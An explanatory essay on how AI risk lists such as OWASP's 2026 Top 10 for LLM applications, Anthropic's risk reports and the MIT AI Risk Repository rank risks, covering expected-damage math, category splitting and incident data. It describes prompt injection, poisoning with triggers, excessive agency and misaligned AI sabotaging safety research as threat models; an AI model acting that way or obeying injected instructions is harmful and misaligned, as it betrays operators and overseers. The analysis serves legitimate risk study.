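# How AI risk taxonomies decide what counts as the top risk

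## AI risk lists and what they are for

An AI risk list names ways artificial intelligence can cause harm and usually marks some as more important than others. Security projects, governments, AI companies and academic groups publish these lists. Companies use them to choose which tests to run and which safeguards to pay for, and lawmakers use them to decide where to impose legal duties.

AI risk lists published in 2026 have different risks at the top. In February, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers four threats, two of them about chemical and biological weapons. In June, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported the ratings of 272 experts, who placed "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, weapons design and cyber-offense, among the most severe risks of the next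 five years. In August, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, released its new guide to the most critical security risks in applications built on large language models, the kind of AI that produces text and code. OWASP (2026) put prompt injection first, which is not among the four threats in Anthropic's report. Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. None of the guide's ten entries is about weapons.

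These results can all be right, because the three groups asked different questions. OWASP wrote for people who build and defend applications and need to know which weakness to deal with first. The developer of a customer-service chatbot, for example, can do a lot about prompt injection but almost nothing about biological weapons. Saeri and colleagues wanted to help decision-makers divide limited resources among 24 risks to society. Anthropic asked which catastrophes its own models might help cause.

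A single company can need two lists for different purposes. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts the cases into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one to copy its abilities). Most of these areas, including fraud, have no heading of their own in the February report, which covers what could go catastrophically wrong rather than what the company has caught people doing.

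### The terms, in one kitchen

Comparing the lists takes some vocabulary, and a household that fries food in a pan of hot oil can illustrate all of it.

The hot oil is a *hazard*, something that can cause harm. The *harm* is the damage itself, such as a blistered hand or a death in a house fire. *Risk* is the possibility that the hazard leads to the harm, and people judge it by likelihood and severity.

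*Likelihood* is the probability of a harm within a stated period. The length of the period matters because a fire with a 1 in 50,000 chance each year has about a 1 in 1,000 chance over fifty years. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about the period from late 2025 to late 2030, so a danger the experts expected only in the 2040s would score low.

*Severity* is how large the harm is if it happens, measured in deaths, in money or on a scale of described levels. The same level name can mean different things on different scales. "Catastrophic" on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used meant more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The UK's National Risk Register applies the word to an event with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier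 Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Counting deaths alone, a disaster that killed 5,000 people would be catastrophic in the British register but only "severe" on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used. Anthropic sets no number and uses the word for harms on the order of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

*Tractability* is how much a given effort would reduce a risk. A lid within reach of the stove costs almost nothing and will smother burning oil, so an oil fire is a tractable risk. Small splashes are less tractable, since even careful cooks get them.

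*Permanence* is how far a harm, once done, cannot be undone; many sources write "irreversible" instead. A blister heals and a death does not.

*Marginal risk* is the risk that something adds to what already existed. If a household replaces a frying pan with an electric fryer, the fryer's marginal risk is its risk minus the pan's, which could be negative if the fryer has a good thermostat. For AI, marginal risk depends on the baseline, and the sources choose different ones. The Frontier Model Forum compares a model with existing tools such as search engines. Anthropic compares its models with other developers' AI systems, and separately estimates what it calls absolute risk, the level that would result if every developer had models and practices like its own. A new model can add little marginal risk even when absolute risk is high, for example if a rival already sells an equally dangerous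 model.

A *threat model* describes a path from a capability, through an actor or a failure, to a specific harm. For example, a cook heats oil and leaves the room to answer the door, then the oil ignites and the flames reach the cupboards. Writing out these steps shows where someone could interrupt them, such as with a timer, a lid or a smoke alarm, while a list entry that only says "fire" does not. One of Anthropic's threat models starts with a person who has little money and basic technical training, continues with a model that supplies the missing knowledge, and ends with the use of a chemical or biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum describes analysts who either start from a disaster and ask how AI might contribute to it, or start from a model's abilities and ask what they might lead to.

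### Sorting and ordering

A *taxonomy* sorts risks into named categories, and a *ranking* puts categories in order of importance. People often confuse the two because one document can do both, but a taxonomy doesn't need an order. The 24 categories in the expert study came from an earlier taxonomy, for which Slattery and colleagues reviewed 74 existing frameworks and found that 24 categories could cover most of the 1,725 risks in them. That taxonomy doesn't show which categories matter most, so Saeri and colleagues ran their survey to rank them.

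Some lists, such as OWASP's, explicitly rank their risks by number. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) gives the full order, from prompt injection at number one to improper output handling at number ten. Numbering also makes it easy to see when a risk changes rank. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that "excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third. An application has this weakness when it gives a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires.

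Other rankings are implicit: a few risks receive special duties and the rest do not. The company's standing rulebook, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), works this way. It names four thresholds of capability or use and attaches safeguards to each:

- help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons;
- help for well-resourced teams in making new weapons of that kind, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse;
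- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems with enough access and independence to sabotage the organization that relies on them;
- automated research in fields where very fast progress could upset international security.

Anthropic also researches child safety, self-harm, political bias, effects on jobs and the use of its models in cyberattacks, but it handles these outside the policy. In effect, it ranks risks by whether the policy covers them. The four risks in the policy seem to be in no order of importance, since the policy starts with weapons and the February report starts with sabotage. But the report does grade the current level of each risk. It rates new chemical and biological weapons slightly higher, at "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and the other three at some version of "very low".

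Implicit rankings are easy to miss and can change without any entry visibly moving up or down. By August, when Anthropic issued the next edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), it had revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for new weapons. Such revisions can change when extra safeguards apply without changing the headings.

### Who publishes the lists

Most lists belong to one of three families. Industry lists, such as OWASP's, come from practitioners and cover faults that an engineer can fix. Government frameworks range from voluntary guidance to statutes that attach legal duties to harms above a defined size. The best-known American guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a method for ranking risks rather than a finished ranking. As Saeri and colleagues summarize it, organizations have to triage because resources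 are finite and risks differ in severity. The third family consists of AI companies' threat models. The Frontier Model Forum found a good deal of agreement among its members' frameworks, all of which cover at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

Expert surveys include risks from different families. The same people can score both a security problem and a social one, such as unemployment. No engineering list does this, but the survey scores are opinions.

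| Issuer | Intended user | Unit listed | Main ranking rule | Top entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, Top 10 for LLM Applications | Developers, architects, security teams | Vulnerability in an application | Practitioners' judgment, set beside incident records | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency |
| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework | Organizations that build or use AI | None fixed; the user supplies the risks | Triage by severity | None |
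| Frontier Model Forum, shared domains | AI developers | Capability or use that could lead to extreme harm | Entry test, no order | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; autonomous behavior |
| Anthropic, February risk report | The company, policymakers, the public | Threat model | Likelihood and damage together, with a clear role for AI; no order | Sabotage; automated research; known-type and new chemical or biological weapons |
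| Anthropic, threat intelligence report | Authorities, industry, the public | Observed misuse | Most notable and novel cases; no order | Seven areas, including cyber operations and fraud |
| Saeri and colleagues, expert survey | Governments, companies, other decision-makers | Mixed: capabilities, uses, harms and social conditions | Experts' mean severity rating over five years | Dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics; weapons and cyberattacks |

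The lists disagree more because they include different kinds of things, as the "unit listed" column shows, than because they use different ranking rules. Prompt injection is a vulnerability, while a biological attack is a use of AI that ends in harm. Asking which is the bigger risk makes little sense when they are different kinds of things, and an attacker might even exploit the first to carry out the second.

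### Probability times size

Where two entries are of the same kind, there is a textbook rule for comparing them. Take every outcome that a hazard could lead to, multiply its probability by its size, and add up the results:

expected damage = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Here each p is the probability of one outcome within the chosen period, and each s is the size of that outcome. Anthropic gives this rule in a footnote to its criteria for choosing threat models, and adds that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally about which threats would score high. Saeri and colleagues attribute much the same idea to ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, which they say advises organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then spend on them in proportion. The ranking step is sound as far as it goes, but the spending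 step is more doubtful because it ignores how easily each risk can be reduced. If a cheap lid removes most of the danger of fire, the household has no reason to keep spending on fire just because fire once scored high.

Suppose the kitchen has a one in two chance each year of causing a minor burn, which costs $400 in treatment and lost work. It also has a one in 50,000 chance each year of a fire that kills someone, a loss the household values at $10 million.

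- Burn: 1/2 × $400 = $200 a year
- Fatal fire: 1/50,000 × $10,000,000 = $200 a year

The frying pan's expected damage is $400 a year, half from burns and half from fatal fires. A thousand such households would record about 500 burns in a year and almost certainly no fatal fire, so a ranking by recorded incidents would put burns first and might omit fatal fires.

The first probability is also more reliable than the second, because it is based on five hundred burns a year. The second could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and at one chance in 5,000 the fire would account for $2,000 a year, far more than everything else. Most estimates for advanced AI are more like the second. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can often work from the failure rates of components, whereas numbers for AI, where they exist, tend to come from asking experts.

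The rule can still make an argument more precise when nobody knows the numbers. Anthropic uses it to explain why sabotage by an AI system belongs beside weapons, although sabotage in itself may kill no one. If a global catastrophe has probability p and size S, its expected damage is pS. Suppose sabotage inside an AI company, such as tampering with safety research, raises the probability by half, to 1.5p. Expected damage then rises to 1.5pS. The sabotage accounts for the extra 0.5pS, so it is about half as serious as the catastrophe itself, whatever the values of p and S. This result assumes that the sabotage takes place. If the chance of that is one in ten, the extra falls to 0.05pS, so the comparison depends heavily on a probability that is hard to estimate.

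### Breaking the tie

The fire and the burn each have an expected damage of $200, so the household has no reason to deal with the fire first based on expected damage alone. But if it prefers to prevent permanent harm, and so counts permanent damage at one and a half times its face value, the fire scores $300 against the burn's $200 and goes first.

This preference would hardly ever matter if the household used it only to break ties, because real estimates are almost never equal. The household could instead use it as a weight, which can overturn the plain rule. If the fire counts one and a half times as much, it stays ahead even if the burns cost $290 a year. But this may count the same thing twice, because the $10 million presumably already reflects the fact that death is permanent.

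The better argument for giving priority to permanent harms is that risk estimates can be wrong. A household that has underestimated its risk of burns will find out within a year or two and can buy longer tongs, but one that has underestimated its risk of fire finds out when the house burns down. People can correct their estimates after a reversible harm and may not be able to after a permanent one, so it makes sense to lean toward preventing permanent harms even after weighing them as honestly as possible. The Frontier Model Forum makes the related point that extreme AI risks typically give developers too little warning to react in time.

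One of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The policy adds that irreversible would generally mean unnoticed, so tampering that staff catch and repair would usually not meet the threshold.

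## Deciding which risks can appear on the list

Any rule for comparing risks, including one that gives extra weight to permanent harm, needs a list of risks to compare. Whoever draws up the list decides which risks it covers and how finely to divide them, and both choices affect the ranking before anyone scores the risks.

Prompt injection comes first on OWASP's list for language-model applications, but it could not have come first in the survey by Saeri and colleagues because it was not one of the 24 risks that the experts scored. It would fall under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", an entry that also includes poisoned training data and flaws in graphics processors. The survey also has a single entry for cyberattacks and weapons of every kind, while Anthropic's February report has two for chemical and biological weapons alone. OWASP has a separate list for AI agents.

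### Where the 24 entries came from

The 24 risks come from the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) presented a first version with 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. A later version, published under the same title (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026), has 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and similar frameworks.

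The team wanted broad classifications of AI risk in English, so it left out documents about a single kind of risk, industry or place. A study of AI and bioterrorism, for example, would not have qualified. In April 2024 the researchers searched a large academic database and seven archives of unpublished papers, then followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. This gave them 17,288 records. Software that learned from their choices moved the most promising records to the front, and they quit screening after 7,945, when relevant ones had stopped appearing. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and members of the public have since proposed another 122 documents, and the team accepted 31 of them.

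Five researchers then copied out the risks in each document, keeping the original wording. They counted categories and subcategories separately, so a framework that listed "privacy risks" and, under that, the leaking of sensitive information counted as two risks. The total therefore depends heavily on how finely the source documents divide their risks. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 600 risk categories, and nine added that December contributed about 200. The April frameworks probably divided risks into longer lists rather than identifying three times as many dangers.

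The team sorted the risks in two ways. One was a causal taxonomy, which records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing some goal, and whether it happens before or after the system is deployed. In the sources, 42% of the risks were attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans, with the rest unclear or mixed. Of all the risks, 62% were described as arising after deployment and only 13% before it.

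The domain taxonomy, which supplied the 24 entries, sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. To build it, Slattery and colleagues tried to fit 100 risks from the database into the six broad areas of a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. Many of the risks that didn't fit involved technical failures and weak security, so the team added a seventh area and some new subcategories, such as governance failure. After trying another 100 risks, the team dropped a separate entry for lethal autonomous weapons, which now fall under cyberattacks and weapons.

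The team then sorted the remaining 577 risks and split the entry "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which had covered both how a system behaves and what it is able to do. The experts later rated the new entry for abilities, "dangerous capabilities", the most severe of all. Without the split, the survey's top risk would have been different, or at least had a different name.

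That made 23 subdomains, and the team later added a 24th for risks from interactions between AI systems. Other projects use these categories too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, offers a classification of its incidents under 23 of them, so incident counts based on that classification depend on how the repository divides risks.

Many risks could fit in several subdomains, but Slattery and colleagues put each risk in only one, and usually a single researcher decided which. They acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. They placed 1,506 of the 1,725 risks. The others were too vague or were not really risks, such as an entry in one source that read "Governance - Regulation".

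### Counting mentions

Slattery and colleagues also counted how many of the source documents mention each domain and subdomain.

| Domain | Share of documents | Share of all risks | Subdomains, with share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% | Lack of capability or robustness 56%; AI pursuing its own goals 49%; lack of transparency 30%; dangerous capabilities 26%; multi-agent risks 7%; AI welfare and rights 3% |
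| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | 19% | Inequality and worse jobs 44%; power centralization 41%; environmental harm 38%; devaluation of human effort 32%; governance failure 27%; competitive dynamics 21% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 16% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm 60%; disinformation, surveillance and influence 51%; fraud and scams 37% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 14% | Unfair discrimination 63%; toxic content 33%; unequal performance across groups 16% |
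| Privacy and security | 67% | 13% | Loss of privacy 56%; security vulnerabilities and attacks 34% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | 7% | Loss of human agency 34%; overreliance and unsafe use 33% |
| Misinformation | 47% | 5% | False or misleading information 37%; loss of consensus reality 16% |

The order of domains in this table, from AI safety failures at the top to misinformation at the bottom, may partly reflect how many subdomains each one has. A document counts toward a domain if it mentions any one of its subdomains, and the top two domains have the most, with six each. For example, 77% of documents mention some socioeconomic or environmental harm, although no single harm in that group appears in more than 44%.

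The individual percentages don't measure importance either, because a mention counts the same whether the document considers the risk likely or unlikely, enormous or trivial. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture likelihood or severity. Only 21% of the documents mention "competitive dynamics", in which companies or countries race each other and release unsafe systems. But the experts in the later survey, who did judge severity, put it among the top five risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

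Some of the 74 documents draw on the same work. Three are taxonomies that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021, 2022 and 2023. All three cover the same 13 subdomains, and the 2023 paper adds two more. Each of the 13 therefore gets three mentions from what is largely one body of work. Counting mentions also favors risks that people have discussed for a long time. Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of the documents, which may only mean that few people had used interacting AI agents when most of the documents came out.

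Counting mentions is more useful for finding gaps. The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains and none covers them all, so a company that uses one framework as its checklist will probably miss most of the subdomains. The counts don't measure whether the missing ones are important.

The names of risks can also be ambiguous. "Privacy" can mean a model leaking personal data from its training or a government using AI to watch its citizens. The repository files leaks under privacy and mass surveillance under malicious use, so someone who looks up how often people worry about privacy will find the 56% figure and may not notice that much of the worry about surveillance is filed elsewhere.

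### Splitting and merging

How a list divides risks can change which one ranks first. Suppose 100 people each vote for the AI risk that worries them most, and 45 choose false content, 30 choose cyberattacks and 25 choose job losses. The organizers then rerun the vote with false content divided into propaganda, chatbot mistakes and the loss of shared facts. Everyone has the same worries as before, but if the 45 votes split evenly among the three new options, cyberattacks come first.

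| Place | Ballot with three options | Ballot with five options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False content, 45 votes | Cyberattacks, 30 votes |
| 2 | Cyberattacks, 30 votes | Job losses, 25 votes |
| 3 | Job losses, 25 votes | Propaganda, 18 votes |
| 4 | | Chatbot mistakes, 15 votes |
| 5 | | Loss of shared facts, 12 votes |

Splitting false content into three parts has moved it from first place to third at best, and merging them would return it to first. An organizer who wanted cyberattacks to rank first could split false content this way without changing any votes.

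Other ways of scoring respond differently. Expected damage behaves much like votes: if a risk with an expected damage of $45 million a year has three parts that don't overlap, the parts add up to $45 million and each looks smaller than the whole. Probabilities don't simply add. If three harms each have an independent 10% chance of happening within five years, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27.1%

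A list that admitted only risks with a probability of at least 20% would include the merged entry and none of its parts.

When people rate each risk, splitting a concern into several entries can even make it more prominent. Suppose people score every risk from 1 to 5, and false content gets 4.5 while cyberattacks get 4.1. After a split, propaganda, chatbot mistakes and the loss of shared facts might score 4.4, 4.3 and 4.2, because people who worry about the whole subject tend to worry about each part. False content then fills the top three places and pushes cyberattacks from second to fourth. The effect of a split therefore also depends on how the risks are scored.

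The repository contains a real example of this. One entry, "false or misleading information", covers AI systems that accidentally give wrong information. Another, on the loss of consensus reality, covers personalized content that leaves people without a shared understanding of the world. Deliberate disinformation is in a different domain, in an entry that also includes surveillance. By share of documents, the entry containing disinformation ranks fifth among the 24 subdomains, false information ties for tenth, and loss of consensus reality ties for twenty-first.

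Slattery and colleagues coded 49 of the 74 documents (66%) as mentioning at least one of these three. Merged into a single entry, the three would overtake unfair discrimination, at 63%, as the most frequently mentioned risk in the repository. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the 49 documents may discuss surveillance but not false information, and because discrimination would also gain from being merged with related risks, such as unequal performance across groups. Still, depending on how the risks are grouped, one could defensibly describe misinformation as the least mentioned domain or false information as the most mentioned concern in the same documents.

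The three are worth keeping apart because they have different causes. The sources attribute 55% of the risks under false information to AI systems acting unintentionally, and 68% of those under disinformation and surveillance to people acting on purpose. Under loss of consensus reality, the largest group of risks (41%) has no clear culprit or intention. The remedies differ too. A more accurate model would make fewer unintentional errors, but it might also be more useful to a propagandist.

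Separate entries make sense for someone choosing remedies, because each entry should point to something a person could do. Someone who wants to know how much AI threatens public knowledge as a whole needs a merged entry. No level of detail suits both, and a ranking is easier to trust if its publisher explains why it divided the risks as it did.

### Company and government rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by researchers at Stanford, Virginia Tech and several other institutions, divides risks much more finely. The researchers read, line by line, eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They found 314 categories of risk, which they grouped into 45 broader categories, then grouped those into 16, and those into 4.

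Some of the 314 categories exist only because of one company's choice of words. Several developers restricted the use of their models for legal, medical or financial advice. Google's rules for its Gemma models also mentioned accounting and government services, so the researchers created two more categories. If each category counted equally, Google could have changed the balance of the list by adding a few examples to its rules.

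The researchers compared companies at the level with 45 headings and found considerable overlap. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the headings. Companies agreed most on computer security. More than ten of the 13 sets of company policies referred to attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, while only six explicitly discussed the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. Company and government policies differed more in their level of detail. Government policies tended to name broad social concerns and often omitted narrower ones that company policies addressed, such as a chatbot that promotes self-harm.

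DeepSeek had the widest coverage and was the only one of the companies that served users in the EU, the US and China. Some of the headings it covered came from Chinese rules against "subverting state power" or "undermining national unity", which the researchers believe lead to censorship. A longer list of prohibited uses is therefore not always safer, and it doesn't show how well a company enforces its rules.

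*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* also excludes the policies that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, because the researchers wanted rules that forbid users to do something. This leaves a large gap in the 314 categories as a picture of what AI companies worry about, since the excluded policies are where the companies discuss catastrophes most directly.

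The comparison is now mostly of historical interest because companies often revise their usage rules, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the American documents it covered, an executive order by President Biden. The MIT AI Risk Repository now has a project to map AI governance documents, with an update in April 2026.

### Lists that leave the ranking to the reader

Some publishers choose which risks to list but don't rank them. In 2024 NIST issued a *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1) as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. It lists twelve risks in alphabetical order, including confabulation (a model confidently stating things that are false), data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons come first because of the alphabetical order, but readers might well assume that the first entry is the most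 serious.

NIST's profile doesn't rank its twelve risks, but NIST still had to decide which ones to include. Slattery and colleagues found that the twelve touch all seven of the repository's domains but only 10 of its 24 subdomains. An organization can work through the whole profile, believe it has been thorough, and never consider the other 14 subdomains.

The Risk Management Framework leaves each organization to rank its own risks and decide how much risk to accept. This is sensible for a document meant for almost everyone, because no single order would suit every organization. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patients' records would probably put confabulation near the top, while a film studio might start with intellectual property.

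The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is written for a different readership, mainly governments, but it also doesn't rank risks. An international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it. They sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are broad effects on society such as disruption of the labor market. Experts who disagree about whether cyberattacks matter more than unemployment can still agree on the evidence about each, and a forced ranking might have led some of the report's authors to withdraw. It would also have required a common scale for harms as different as a pandemic and a loss of personal autonomy.

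An unranked list is also less sensitive to how risks are split or merged. If NIST divided confabulation into two entries, no other risk would lose its place.

An unranked list is least helpful to readers who can't address every risk. A small company with one security engineer and twelve headings still has to choose where to start. Its budget will end up ranking the risks anyway, and may favor those that are cheap to fix or embarrassing to ignore. A published ranking can also be badly wrong, but critics can see and question it, which they can't do with a company's private budget.

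## Ranking by practitioner votes and incident records

Unlike NIST's profile, OWASP's list for language-model applications gives a small company an order in which to address risks. For the first two editions, OWASP based that order on the opinions of people who build and defend software. In August 2026 it combined their opinions with a count of incidents, and the opinions and the count differed widely for two of the ten risks.

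### The 2023 and 2025 lists

OWASP credits the first version, from 2023, to Steve Wilson, then at the software security company Contrast Security. In an interview about the 2026 edition, Wilson told ReversingLabs, another security company, that the risks were purely theoretical at the start. He recalled that prompt injection had looked comparable to SQL injection, an old database attack that careful programmers can largely prevent.

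In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text, such as a search box. Programmers stop this with a parameterized query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page the application fetches all reach the model in one stream, and the model may follow instructions from any part of it. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every remedy therefore "lowers probability without reaching zero".

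For the second edition, the project surveyed people to rank candidate areas, according to a 2024 article reposted on malware.news. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing and monitoring tools for AI applications, traces how the categories changed from the first edition. OWASP dropped insecure plugins as a separate risk and covered the subject under excessive agency and supply chain instead. It added two risks, leaks of a model's hidden instructions and weaknesses in the search systems that feed documents to models. It also merged model theft with denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system, into "unbounded consumption".

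That merger shows that combining risks doesn't always move them up a list. Denial of service ranked fourth in 2023 and model theft tenth, and the entry that combined them ranked tenth. A merged entry gets the combined votes of its parts only if people vote as they did before, and here they were judging a new entry with a new name.

OWASP dated the result November 18, 2024, and called it the 2025 edition.

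### How the 2026 edition combines votes and incidents

For the 2026 edition, the project leaders gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, or 14%, had no effect on the ranking. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had enough data for it "to really weigh into the decision making".

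The vote still counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders regard the list as a consensus product and didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incidents differ widely, but too little for imperfect data to change the whole list.

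These records are loosely called "incidents." A vulnerability database lists known software flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them, while a harm database lists events in which something went wrong. Probably only some of the records show what has caused real-world harm, although Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, described the incident data that way to ReversingLabs.

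The 6,639 incident records also lack a denominator, the number of applications in which each kind of incident could have occurred. OWASP's older and better-known Top 10 for web applications draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan, and data like that can show what share of applications has a given flaw. With the incident records alone, if one kind of incident appears twice as often as another, it may be twice as likely in any given application, or twice as many applications may be exposed to it.

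A weighting of three to one also leaves open what OWASP averages. One possibility is places. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have been eleventh at best on incidents alone, which gives it an average place of:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure did about equally well in the practitioner vote and the incident records. If it ranked second in both, its average rank of 2 would have put it first. OWASP kept prompt injection first, so it probably didn't simply average the ranks. Averaging scores could produce the published result if prompt injection was far enough ahead in the vote. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how this could work.

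| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Vote 75%, incidents 25% | Vote 50%, incidents 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 10 | 73.75 | 52.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Misinformation | 25 | 85 | 40 | 55 |

With these scores, prompt injection ranks first at OWASP's weighting and last of the three at equal weights. It loses first place once incidents count for about 30%. The real scores will differ, but the rank of any risk that scores very high in the vote and very low in the record will depend on the weighting in the same way. The project leaders gave the vote 75% to protect a consensus, and their reasons don't show that voters are three times as reliable as the record.

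### What moved

| 2026 place | Risk | 2025 place | Move | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | None | Input makes the model follow instructions that the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | None | Private data or passwords leak through answers, logs or other outputs |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Up 3 | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires |
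| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Down 1 | A model, dataset or component from elsewhere is faulty or is not what its label claims |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Down 1 | Someone corrupts the model or its data, sometimes with effects that appear only on a trigger |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Up 4 | Requests overload the service or run up huge bills, or outsiders copy the model through its answers |
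| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Up 2 | People or software act on a wrong but believable answer |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Down 1 | Outsiders extract instructions or tool descriptions meant only for the model |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Down 1 | Faults in the search system that selects material for the model |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Down 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

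Excessive agency rose because practitioner votes and incident records both supported a higher rank. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, a maker of password software, told ReversingLabs that most early applications were simple chat tools, but that by 2026 agents with memory, tools and file access had become the norm. An agent that only needs to read a mailbox, for example, may also have permission to send from it.

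Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency should rank so high. Maccherone argues that a system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, so limiting that agency could make an organization less secure. This is mostly an objection to limiting agency as a remedy. A company could accept that agents with too many permissions do a lot of damage and still prefer Maccherone's remedy, which is to detect failures quickly and let the system adapt.

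Unbounded consumption rose even further. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary by a company that sells code-checking tools, attributes the rise to the vote. One request to an agent can set off hundreds of paid operations, including repeated calls to the model. An attacker can therefore cause a large bill while spending almost nothing, and an agent stuck in a loop can cause one with no attacker involved.

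Improper output handling fell the furthest, even though OWASP widened its scope. Patel told ReversingLabs that it dropped "because everything above it got more urgent", which is a fair reason not to treat a lower rank as a smaller danger. But that doesn't fully explain the fall. All five risks ranked below output handling in 2025 have passed it, including vector and embedding weaknesses, which slipped a place itself and whose scope OWASP left unchanged. Output handling must therefore also have done worse than that entry in the votes or the incident records.

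### Prompt injection and the defense effect

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten in a ranking by raw incident counts. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few clean examples reach a public database. As a result, OWASP says, "the public count understates the risk" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine).

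The idea makes sense. A country that vaccinates nearly every child against measles records few cases, and it would be foolish to conclude that measles is harmless and stop vaccinating. But a country that measles had never reached would also record few cases, and so would one whose doctors didn't report them. A low count fits all three countries, and the same problem arises with prompt injection:

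recorded incidents = serious attempts × share that succeed × share reported × share filed as prompt injection

Strong defenses lower the share that succeed. Under-reporting and misclassification lower the shares reported and correctly filed. If practitioners have overestimated the risk, there may simply be few serious attempts. With invented numbers, each explanation can produce the same record:

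| Explanation | Serious attempts | Succeed | Reported | Filed as prompt injection | Successful attacks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defenses | 10,000 | 1% | 40% | 50% | 100 | 20 |
| Under-reporting | 10,000 | 10% | 4% | 50% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Misclassification | 10,000 | 10% | 40% | 5% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Overestimated risk | 1,000 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 100 | 20 |

In this example, under-reporting and misclassification each hide a thousand successful attacks, ten times as many as occur under the other two explanations, strong defenses and overestimated risk. Those two leave the same number of victims but call for opposite decisions. If defenses are stopping 10,000 attempts, more attacks will succeed when a company relaxes them, but if there are few attempts, the company might safely spend some of its defense budget elsewhere.

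Several facts suggest that defenses aren't the only reason for the low count. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells security testing, accepts that defenses lower the count but also describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route, and defenses can't be keeping the count low where there are none.

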